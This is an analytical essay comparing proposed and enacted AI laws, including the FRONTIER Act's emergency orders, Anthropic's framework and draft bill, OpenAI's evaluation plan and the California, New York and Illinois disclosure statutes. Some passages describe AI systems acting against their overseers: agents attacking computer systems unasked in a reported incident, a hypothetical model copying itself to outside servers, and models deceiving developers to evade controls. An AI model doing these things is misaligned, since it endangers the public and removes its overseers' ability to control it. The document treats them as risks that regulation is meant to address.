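The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced on September 23, 2026, goes further than any of these plans. According to their summary, nobody could ever develop or deploy a system that matched or exceeded human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". The ban would also cover any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

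For less powerful systems, the bill combines a pause with a licence. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that work on models trained with 10²⁵ or more operations would stop at once, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell such a system. Roll Call adds that companies would have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public deployment, which would give the department a full veto.

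If a president never filled the department's posts, or the department never finished its rules, the pause would keep the whole industry halted even if the department never refused an application. The threshold could also change. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* that the department's secretary would have full authority to define "advanced" AI and adjust the definition as the technology progressed.

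Some of the people the bill would restrict support it. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind among its backers, but says it was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress of the time. After the November elections, Wilkins found that it was gaining support among the incoming Democratic majority, although moderates hadn't committed to it. Not all groups worried about superintelligence support the bill. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

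Casar has also acknowledged the complaint that a mandatory American pause makes little sense without an international agreement. The bill would direct the government to seek one, but the pause would not depend on reaching it.

### What the Hawley–Blumenthal bill would forbid

The text of Hawley and Blumenthal's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938; U.S. Senate, 2025) is much weaker than these proposals, though the bill is often grouped with them. It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers of these models would have to take part and hand over whatever the department needed for the programme, potentially including code, training data and weights. Nobody could deploy a covered model without meeting those duties, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

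The bill would not let the department forbid a model's release because of bad test results, although the trade publication Biometric Update described the scheme as "pre-market approvals". The department would test a model for risks such as loss of control or use as a weapon, then give the developer a formal report. A developer that cooperated fully could learn that its model was good at helping people make weapons and lawfully release it the next day. A developer that refused to hand over the weights would break the law by releasing its model, even if the model was harmless.

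*The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that wants to prevent superintelligence, more accurately reads the bill as requiring developers to disclose information before deployment. It welcomes this but criticises the lack of a duty to disclose before training or internal use. The bill is less clear about training than this criticism suggests. It defines a developer to include anyone "taking steps to initiate a training run", so the department could argue that it may request information that early. But a covered system is one that "was trained" above the threshold, which suggests that the department may request information only after training. The deployment ban clearly doesn't cover internal use, because "deploy" means giving access to someone outside the developer's custody.

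The department might still gain some power to delay releases. The bill doesn't define what counts as taking part, set a deadline for tests or limit how many times the department can ask for more material. A developer that released a model while a request was outstanding would risk the daily fine. At the minimum rate, the fine would total $365 million a year. That would hurt, but it is less than the billions that Belfield expected a single frontier training run to cost before long.

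Two limits would restrain the programme. The department could propose a new definition of a covered system, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution, which normally needs the president's signature. The programme would also end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The text doesn't separately end the ban on deployment, though a duty to join a programme that no longer existed would be hard to enforce.

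The bill could nevertheless lead to a real licence. Within 360 days the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on certification and licensing, and update it every year. It would also have to develop options for controlling superintelligence, including nationalisation. By June 2026 the bill had not advanced since it was introduced and referred to committee on the same day, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Both this bill and the Sanders–Casar bill lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

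### The power to stop a whole field

The main objection to a full licence is that it would let one agency stop an entire field on very broad grounds. The agency could refuse every application, set a requirement that nobody knew how to meet, or never decide. Lorica (2026), a sceptic who prefers to apply existing law sector by sector, asks in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* who would set the criteria and decide that a model was safe enough. The definition of "safe" might also become very broad. S. 2938 lists "significant erosion" of healthy labour markets, along with loss of control, among the incidents its tests should look for. If Congress later required models to pass those tests, the agency could refuse a model because it might put people out of work.

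Supporters reply that the licence would affect very few companies. *Certified Safe* uses a compute threshold to exempt all but the most capable models, and Belfield expected regulators to deal with five to ten large companies, each doing one or two frontier training runs a year. Casar said the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. Supporters also argue that when the possible harm is catastrophic, an agency should tolerate very little risk, and that only the power to refuse a licence gives it enough control.

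The worry that licensing could stop the field remains even though most software companies would never apply, because the few that did would make up nearly the whole frontier. The thresholds also vary in how much they exempt. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model would therefore count as advanced under the Sanders–Casar bill and ControlAI's plan, but fall well below the line in *Certified Safe*. Efficiency gains make any fixed line less reliable. *Certified Safe* notes that a model with 7 billion parameters in late 2023 outperformed the best model of 2021, which had 280 billion. Raising the threshold would spare more developers but leave more of these efficient models unlicensed.

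Some supporters don't really dispute the objection, because they want an agency that can stop the field. Sanders compared AI development to driving towards a cliff and said, "You hit the brakes." ControlAI would prohibit AI that surpassed human intelligence in general tasks and bar AI systems from improving other AI systems. Lorica asks whether similar bans would cover a coding agent that improves a training pipeline. As worded, ControlAI's ban probably would, and it would apply even to models too small to need a training licence.

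## The case for a narrow government power to block dangerous models

Supporters of a narrow blocking power agree with supporters of licensing that the government must be able to stop a model that could cause a catastrophe, but they don't want it to be able to stop much else. Under their plans, a developer could train, use and release a model without asking permission. The government could step in only if it could show that the model threatened mass casualties or enormous damage in one of a few ways listed in the law, and a court would review its reasons.

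Supporters of a narrow power base their case partly on the lack of a complete standard for approving models. An agency that must approve every model needs such a standard, and even *Certified Safe* concedes that nobody can write one yet. A bad standard would delay every release, including models that could never cause a catastrophe, whereas a power to block delays no release until an official uses it.

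Supporters of a narrow power also distrust government. If frontier models become important to armies, police forces and the economy, whoever controls an agency with a broad veto could favour friendly companies and punish critics. A short list of grounds for blocking a model would make this harder, because officials would have to allege a danger of mass death and produce evidence for it.

A narrow power may also be easier to pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws up to June 2026 by the Washington think tank CSIS, found that the most demanding state bills had gained little support, while more modest ones, close to what companies already did, had become law.

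### Amodei's June 2026 proposal

The best-known advocate of such a power is Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, whose Claude models would be subject to it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei explained why Anthropic had previously asked only for transparency laws. In 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules would probably have missed the important ones. Anthropic had seen this happen with its own voluntary safety policy. Amodei wrote that with a fixed list of requirements, items that hardly matter can easily take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks aren't on the list.

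By mid-2026 Amodei thought the risks were clear enough to justify binding rules. The main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how much frontier AI could threaten computer security. He expected that biological risks might come next, followed soon after by AI systems acting dangerously on their own.

Under the proposal, a qualified third party would have to test every model above a compute threshold. If the tests pointed to unacceptable risks, the government could "block or deter" deployment. It could do so only for four kinds of risk, and the law would have to guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions.

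Amodei presented this as regulation modelled on the FAA. The comparison fits the testing better than the veto, because a new airliner cannot enter service until the FAA approves it, while Anthropic's plan would let a model go on sale unless the government acted.

Amodei would support tougher measures if the most powerful systems came to threaten humanity as a whole, making them more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" than aeroplanes. That might happen fairly soon. The essay gives severe biological risks as an example, because attackers would have a strong advantage over defenders, but it doesn't specify the measures or how anyone would know when they were needed.

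Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) was much more worried. AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had also attacked computer systems without being asked to. The damage was minimal, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. That threat is close to the condition in the June essay, but the new plan didn't include a licence. It called for outside evaluators with employee-like access to each frontier company, common limits on the pace of progress among companies in democracies, and talks with authoritarian governments.

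### Anthropic's framework

Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026), published with the June essay, gives the details. The rules would apply to a developer that trains models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The developer would have to test its models for four risks: biological weapons, offensive hacking, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. It would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator to review it in public.

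A government agency could then act if it found one of four violations:

- The developer hadn't completed or published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator wasn't independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator didn't get enough time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant risk of catastrophe from the models as deployed, even with safeguards.

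The agency could seek fines or a ban on deploying further models until the developer fixed the problem. In extreme cases, it could seek limits on the use of models already deployed, but none of these remedies would stop a training run.

Anthropic suggests preventing abuse by requiring the agency to sue for these remedies instead of imposing them itself. If a catastrophe were imminent, the agency might act provisionally, but the measure would be reversed after a set period unless a court upheld it. The agency would also have to treat equally capable models alike.

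Another suggested safeguard would restrict the agency much more, by letting it act only on the four violations and not on its own assessment of the risk. Suppose government scientists find that a model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus, but the developer and a well-qualified evaluator, with plenty of time and access, have both judged the risk low. The agency couldn't ask a court to block the model because of that finding. This would protect developers from an official with a grudge or a pet theory, but it would leave the most important judgement to an evaluator whom the developer may have chosen.

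Anthropic recognises that developers might look for the most lenient evaluator. It suggests the government could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, especially when the stakes are high. Lawmakers could combine these remedies and safeguards in different ways, so the framework describes a range of possible vetoes, some much weaker than others.

### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

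Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the main House bill on July 23, 2026, with five original cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the government stop a model before having to defend the decision, whereas Anthropic suggested enforcement through the courts.

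Section 8 would allow the Secretary of Commerce to suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". Under the bill, a model counts as frontier if its training, including later fine-tuning, used more than 10²⁶ operations.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three things:

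- The model gives help, not publicly available, with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- The model evades the control of its developer or user.

The Secretary could not use section 8 against a model for being biased or putting people out of work. The section's list of grounds for action is much shorter than the Hawley–Blumenthal bill's.

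The Secretary must explain the finding of imminent catastrophic risk in writing, giving the facts and main reasons. If the department has published methods for assessing such risks, it must apply them first and attach the results. The Secretary must also consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security, but doesn't need that official's agreement.

Each order has to identify the model, describe the danger and state the conditions for lifting the order. It can be partial, for instance by barring certain users or allowing the model to run only with particular safeguards. Unless the order provides otherwise, it also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. A developer therefore couldn't avoid the order by fine-tuning and renaming the model.

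In an emergency, the Secretary can first issue a provisional order based on a preliminary judgement rather than a full finding. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days. A final order requires the full written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it repeatedly, for up to 90 days each time, but each renewal requires a new finding based on the facts at that time.

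The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing on a provisional order, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The government has to disclose the information it relied on and bears the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports the order, whereas in drug and reactor licensing the company bears the burden. But a hearing officer chosen by the Secretary can run the hearing, and the Secretary makes the final decision, so the department judges its own case at this stage. An airline that loses its certificate can appeal to a separate agency.

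Before a final order, courts can review a provisional one only on constitutional grounds. After the final order, the developer can sue in the federal district court in Washington, which must set a timetable within 10 days. The court can overturn the order only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. The order stays in force in the meantime unless the judge suspends it.

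The Secretary must send Congress each order within three days and report on the use of the power at least twice a year. A company that violates an order faces a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violates one can go to prison for up to 10 years.

Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would matter because, according to LawAI, a legal research group, the Trump administration used export controls in June 2026 to force Anthropic to withdraw public access to a model.

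### One case through the calendar

Suppose the FRONTIER Act is law in 2027, and a very large developer called Alder is using an unreleased model to write code. The Act would require Alder to hire an independent verifier, an organisation licensed by the government to assess its safety practices. The verifier finds that the model has copied itself to outside servers and can break into the control systems of power companies.

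| Date in 2027 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 1 | The verifier concludes that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk and has 72 hours to tell the Secretary |
| March 4 | The verifier refers the case |
| March 5 | The Secretary serves a provisional order, without advance notice, confining the model to an isolated network |
| March 8 | Deadline for sending the order to Congress |
| March 15 | Alder asks for a hearing on the last permitted day |
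| April 14 | The Secretary upholds the order on the last permitted day |
| April 16 | The Secretary issues a final order, and Alder can now sue |
| July 15 | The final order lapses unless the Secretary has renewed it |

Alder is under the order for 42 days before it can bring an ordinary court challenge. If it fixes the problem, it can ask the Secretary to lift the order sooner, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days. If it ignored the order for 30 days, the civil penalties could reach $300 million.

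The deadlines can also work against the government. The Secretary can issue a final order only while a provisional one is in force. In this case the provisional order would lapse on April 19, 45 days after service, which leaves only five days after the hearing process ends. If the department missed that deadline, Alder could put the model back into use, however dangerous it was, and the Secretary couldn't issue a second provisional order without materially different facts. New drugs, by contrast, stay off the market when the FDA is late.

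### Anthropic's draft bill and its critics

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The draft had the same thresholds for harm as the FRONTIER Act but would have made blocking a model considerably harder. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the risk had to be foreseeable and imminent, and had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have had to petition a federal court and prove its case, and no other agency or official could have suspended a model.

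Under Anthropic's draft, the department in the Alder case would have had to persuade a judge before it could stop anything. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the judge would also have decided every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. Under the FRONTIER Act, a judge would ask only whether the Secretary had acted reasonably and lawfully. If good experts disagreed about what Alder's model could do, a judge would probably uphold the Secretary's order but might well reject a petition under Anthropic's draft.

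Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the court would have to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public. The draft didn't require the court to consider the harm from not blocking the model. Charlie Bullock of LawAI criticised the rules for evaluators, who could certify themselves, and expected them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. The draft would also have overridden some state laws on frontier AI without letting the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or safe models, so tightening the rules would have required another act of Congress.

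Hashim found that the draft improved on the FRONTIER Act in some ways, including its provisions on company security and on models that escape containment. But the draft fell short of Anthropic's framework, which suggested exploring licences for evaluators. The framework also opposed overriding state law unless Congress passed federal rules at least as strong as the framework's toughest proposals.

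陈 (2026), in *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, a Chinese analysis of the draft, observes that no publicly disclosed AI accident would have met the draft's threshold. This is a fair warning that a government might rarely use the power. But the test concerns what a model is likely to do next, which can't be determined from past damage alone. The objection also applies equally to the FRONTIER Act's figures.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the company wanted courts to act quickly in an emergency, as they can for urgent workplace or chemical dangers. He said the power to halt a model was substantial and needed safeguards against abuse, but the standard couldn't be so high "that the power never gets used when it's needed". He added that the thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

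In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, quotes the reply at length and rejects the comparison, arguing that workplace and chemical hazards are ordinary dangers, where a court can sensibly weigh harm against benefit, whereas a mistake with frontier AI could be permanent. Mowshowitz would therefore have the government block the model first and argue about it afterwards, with quick access to the courts. The FRONTIER Act comes much closer to this, though getting to court may take six weeks.

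Anthropic promised to rewrite the part of its October draft on state law. On December 7, Amodei said that the company's team had gone beyond its task by producing something that looked like a bill, and that he had not read the text, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026). In the same post, he supported rules that could delay or block a release on safety grounds. 凤凰网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫迪将亲推美国AI监管护栏，主张联邦规则作为最低标准* (2026) reports that he also backed compulsory tests and audits, waiting periods to slow the use of AI to build better AI, and federal law that would mainly set a minimum states could exceed. If Anthropic follows through, its next proposal will be tougher than the October draft.

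### The European Commission's power to recall a model

The European Union already has such a power. Under Article 93 of its AI Act, the European Commission can request that a developer restrict a general-purpose AI model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission's enforcement powers over these models began on August 2, 2026, a year after the developers' duties took effect. Models already on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

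The Commission has more freedom than the US Secretary of Commerce would have under the FRONTIER Act. It can evaluate a model itself and act where "necessary and appropriate", without showing that a catastrophe is imminent or that 50 people might be hurt. It does not need a court order first, although the developer can challenge its decision in the EU's courts. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk, which applies to the most capable models, includes effects on fundamental rights and on society as a whole.

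The European power starts later, however, because the AI Act generally doesn't apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The Commission would therefore have much less power over Alder's unreleased model than the Secretary would.

### Where the American proposals stand

None of the American proposals was law in early December 2026. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, was pushing for a September committee vote on the FRONTIER Act and wanted to add rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). As of September 17, none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Like the licensing bills, the FRONTIER Act will lapse when this Congress ends.

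The Senate has competing proposals: a draft from Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz with Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and an AI Safety Board proposed by a group of Democrats. Any emergency power in a bill that reaches the president may therefore look quite different from section 8. At the end of November, Amodei again asked Congress to regulate all frontier companies, but Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, found "a chilly reception outside Anthropic".

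### Would an emergency power come too late?

Supporters of licensing object that a power limited to emergencies will be used too late. Before a disaster, the evidence is usually disputed, and a government that has to prove imminent danger may be unable to until people are dying. Past experience supports them. Health secretaries have hardly ever used their "imminent hazard" power over drugs, and the FAA grounded the 737 MAX only after the second crash.

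The Secretary also has to know about the danger. The FRONTIER Act would require only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to retain an independent verifier. A newer company could train an equally powerful model without a verifier. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, all frontier developers would have to publish a report on a new model "before or when" they deploy it. The Secretary might therefore first learn what the model could do on the day the company published its weights, when an order could no longer recall the copies.

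The gap could grow as training becomes more efficient. The Under Secretary could raise the bill's compute threshold but not lower it, so a model below the threshold that was just as dangerous would not be covered until Congress changed the law.

Defenders of a narrow power can reply that the government doesn't have to wait for an attack or even a release. The FRONTIER Act covers development and internal use, and the largest developers' verifiers must report an imminent catastrophic risk within 72 hours. The requirement that a risk be "imminent" may also be easier to meet than it sounds. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk is itself only a material chance of harm. The Secretary could therefore argue that only the chance has to exist now, even if the harm might be a year away. The text could support this reading, though a court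 might reject it because the section's title refers to emergency orders.

The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident shows how much could depend on that reading. The agents did little damage, so an order to block the model would have had to rest on what it might do next. Amodei's warning concerned a more capable future swarm, and a court could reasonably doubt that the existing one posed a billion-dollar risk. Under a licence, the developer would have had to show that its agents were under control, and the incident would have been strong evidence that they weren't.

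Anthropic also answers that lawmakers can start with a light power and strengthen it as models improve and evaluators gain experience. But as with Belfield's gradual licence, they might strengthen it only after a disaster, and Amodei's own estimate of 6 to 12 months leaves them little time to pass a second law.

The provisional order deals better with officials' reluctance to act. With the 737 MAX, the FAA largely had to choose between grounding the whole fleet and leaving it in the air. A Secretary who would never shut down a leading AI company on disputed evidence might still confine one model to an isolated network for 45 days.

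## The case against giving government any veto over AI models

People who oppose any veto disagree about whether testing should be compulsory. OpenAI would require a government evaluation before a frontier model's release, but leave the release decision to the developer. Libertarian and pro-innovation writers would keep testing voluntary and rely on the law to deal with harm afterwards.

### Compulsory tests that can't stop a release

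In 2023 Altman told the Senate that OpenAI favoured a licensing requirement. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, published on June 2, 2026, proposes a much weaker requirement. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, developers of the most capable models would have to let it evaluate those models before public release. CAISI would assess what a model can do, how well its safeguards work and how much risk remains, then recommend changes. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, but could release the model whatever CAISI found.

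Congress would also set a deadline for each evaluation. If CAISI missed it, for example because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could go ahead without penalty. The default would therefore favour the company, as it did for drugs before 1962. But the FDA could still keep a drug off the market by objecting within 60 days. CAISI would have no legal means of blocking a model, even if it finished its evaluation on time and found that the model helps novices make nerve agents.

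OpenAI argues that a new institution should take on duties gradually, as it gets the people and money for them. The company also wants to protect the practice of releasing models in frequent small steps, and it thinks good evaluation needs many independent experts rather than "a single institutional gatekeeper". Its blueprint says that elected governments, not companies, should decide how fast AI advances. But it gives officials only the information to make that decision, and they would need some other law to stop a particular model.

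The blueprint does use the government's power as a customer. Federal agencies could use a frontier system only if it had undergone a recognised safety evaluation. Even this rule would require only that the evaluation take place, whatever its result.

Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviewed the blueprint line by line. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, concludes that the "mandatory" evaluation is closer to "advisory", because an evaluator that can't withhold permission is in effect a well-funded testing team with a disclosure rule. The deadline makes the requirement weakest when CAISI is busiest. If five developers each release four models a year that need evaluation, and CAISI can complete only 12 evaluations, eight models would go on sale without one. Khan suggests giving CAISI a limited extension when it runs late, or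 enough money to keep up. A draft House bill implied about $100 million a year, but hiring experts would be harder than covering the cost of computing, because AI companies pay them far more.

OpenAI also wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks. There are still no agreed methods for measuring loss of control or how much AI is speeding up its own development, so Congress could override working state laws years before the federal system is ready.

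Khan still sees legitimate value in not putting a government censor between a company and its product, and thinks publicity combined with liability can work for most risks. A developer that ignored a published warning would have to explain itself to customers and later perhaps to a jury. The plan is weakest on catastrophes, because neither publicity nor a lawsuit can undo the release.

### The case against any control before release

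In spring 2026 Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an order that would require advanced models to be "proven safe" before public release, like FDA-approved drugs. The White House soon softened this position, and the order it issued in June made testing voluntary. Hassett's remark still prompted some of the clearest arguments against pre-release control.

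Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, two longtime critics of technology regulation, argue in *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* that regulators couldn't know what they were judging. The FDA judges a drug only for the use on its label, and a general-purpose model has no such label. The same model can read a scan, translate a medical record and look for weaknesses in software, and people will find uses for it that nobody tested. An official deciding whether it was "safe" would need to weigh all these uses, as well as the benefits that patients and businesses would lose while they waited for a decision.

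This is a good argument against a licence that requires proof of general safety. It is weaker against a narrow power to block models that pose a specific danger, because an official can find out whether a model guides a novice through making a virus without knowing how useful it would be in radiology.

Thierer and Chilson also contrast the 10 to 15 years it takes to develop a drug with the 10 to 15 months that many AI models last. Research and trials take up most of a drug's development time, and the FDA's own review usually takes about a year, but a review of that length would still take up most of such a model's commercial life.

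Opponents expect pre-approval to favour the largest companies, which can pay for lawyers and survive a delay, over startups, universities and open-source developers. Biber and Ruhl likewise see permits as barriers to entry. A compute threshold would exempt nearly all small developers, but, as Khan notes about OpenAI's tests, a startup would face the cost just as it tried to join the frontier. That would protect the leading companies from the rivals they have most reason to fear.

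In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a technology-policy think tank, rejects the comparison with drugs altogether. He argues that a model is an information product, more like software or publishing than a pill, and that American law generally punishes harmful speech afterwards instead of requiring permission beforehand. Whether the First Amendment forbids a licence is a separate legal question. The comparison with publishing fits a chatbot that writes an essay better than it fits an agent that breaks into a power company's network.

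Castro also doubts that a veto would keep dangerous abilities from criminals, because foreign developers will publish open-weight models that anyone can download. This objection is strongest against a long refusal. If foreign models were a few months behind, blocking an American one could give banks and hospitals those months to repair their software, but not much longer. Castro would focus on repairing insecure software, since attackers already exploit it without advanced AI, and would give CAISI more money to test models in partnership with companies.

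Thierer and Chilson likewise favour voluntary testing, early access for people who defend computer networks, and "rapid response to concrete threats". They don't say what the government could do in such a response. It would have a narrow veto if it could order a company to withdraw a model, rather than only ask.

### The veto that Congress didn't create

Events in June 2026 complicated the case against a government veto. On June 12, according to CSIS, the government barred anyone who wasn't a US citizen from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. It did this through export controls, which exist to keep sensitive technology from foreigners. Anthropic found the order so hard to apply to individual users that it shut the models down for everyone.

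Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, expects formal vetting to bring political favouritism, uncertainty and regulators who serve the companies they oversee. But *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI* (Londoño, 2026) argues that informal vetting is worse in some ways. Fable returned with tighter safeguards after weeks of private talks, and OpenAI delayed another model, reportedly at the White House's request. Outsiders did not know what had made either model too dangerous or what would make it safe enough. The FDA at least has to decide on technical grounds, and companies can challenge its decisions.

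Londoño therefore wants Congress to set clear limits in law, with rules that apply only to significant risks and checks on the officials who apply them. If a president can use export controls to improvise a veto, Congress can't prevent one just by not creating it. It would have to forbid improvised vetoes, as the FRONTIER Act partly would.

### What the three state laws require

California, New York and Illinois have chosen to require disclosure from AI developers rather than government approval of their models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. Disclosure is also needed because few developers report enough about safety testing. A 2025 Future of Life Institute index, cited by CSIS, found that only three of seven leading developers reported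 substantive tests for abilities linked to large-scale dangers such as bioterrorism.

The three laws closely resemble one another. All apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and place heavier duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. The table draws mainly on Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
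|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Time to report a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

A large developer must publish and follow a safety framework, which explains how it finds and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report on each new model by the time it releases the model, and regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of the risks from internal use. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the authorities within 24 hours.

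These duties can expose a careless company and make lying riskier, but the definition of a critical safety incident leaves large gaps. Under the California text, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control counts only if someone dies or is injured. The only other incidents that count are harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to get round its controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois use the same definition. In the earlier example, Alder's model copied itself to outside servers and could break into power companies, but it hurt nobody. Unless it had also deceived Alder, the company might not have to report an incident. The risk might appear in Alder's next summary on internal use, which could be three months away.

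Illinois became the first state to require an annual audit when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). California's bill had once included audits from 2030, but its sponsors dropped them to reduce opposition, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the developer and the auditor can't have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. Finding a suitable auditor may be difficult. Latham & Watkins point out that financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while AI safety researchers may never have conducted a formal audit.

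Under the New York and Illinois registration rules, a large developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This makes the rules resemble licences, but the statement covers matters such as ownership, addresses and contacts, and neither law gives officials a safety test to apply to it. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

### The ban that New York dropped

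New York's law originally went much further. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, required large developers to put in place "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm". It also banned them from deploying a model if doing so would create such a risk. Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, caused by a weapon of mass destruction or by a model acting without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a serious crime.

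The attorney general could have sought an injunction as well as fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for later violations. The law therefore contained a narrow veto, in the form of a court's stop order. The state would have had to prove only that the risk was unreasonable, whereas the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's October draft would require proof that disaster was imminent. The ban would also have reached at least some internal use, because the law defined "deploy" to include using a model.

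Hochul signed the law on condition that lawmakers amend it, and Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that she approved the changes on March 27, 2026. The new text (New York State Senate, 2026) repeals the original and leaves out the ban, the duty to have appropriate safeguards and the power to seek an injunction. "Deploy" now means only giving a model to others. The amendment also narrowed incident reporting, which had covered a model escaping or acting without a user's request whenever this gave evidence of increased risk, even if nobody was hurt.

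The legislature passed the blocking language, and it was still in the text that Governor Hochul first signed in December, but the deal that secured her signature removed it. Cooley also lists annual audits and whistleblower protections among the provisions removed, but the December text contained neither. Lawmakers had removed the whistleblower protections in an earlier amendment, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

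### Does any of this require adequate safeguards?

Critics reply that a company can obey disclosure laws and still release a dangerous model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) contrasted California's law with the original RAISE Act, which would have given the state recourse against a company that failed to protect the public.

The texts largely support the critics. California requires a developer to describe how it reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. No provision sets a minimum standard for those mitigations. Suppose one developer promises in its framework to withhold any model that can help a novice make a virus until its filters stop 99% of dangerous requests, while another promises only that senior staff will discuss the problem. Both frameworks could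 comply. If both companies then released the same model with filters that stopped 60%, only the one with the stricter framework would have broken the law.

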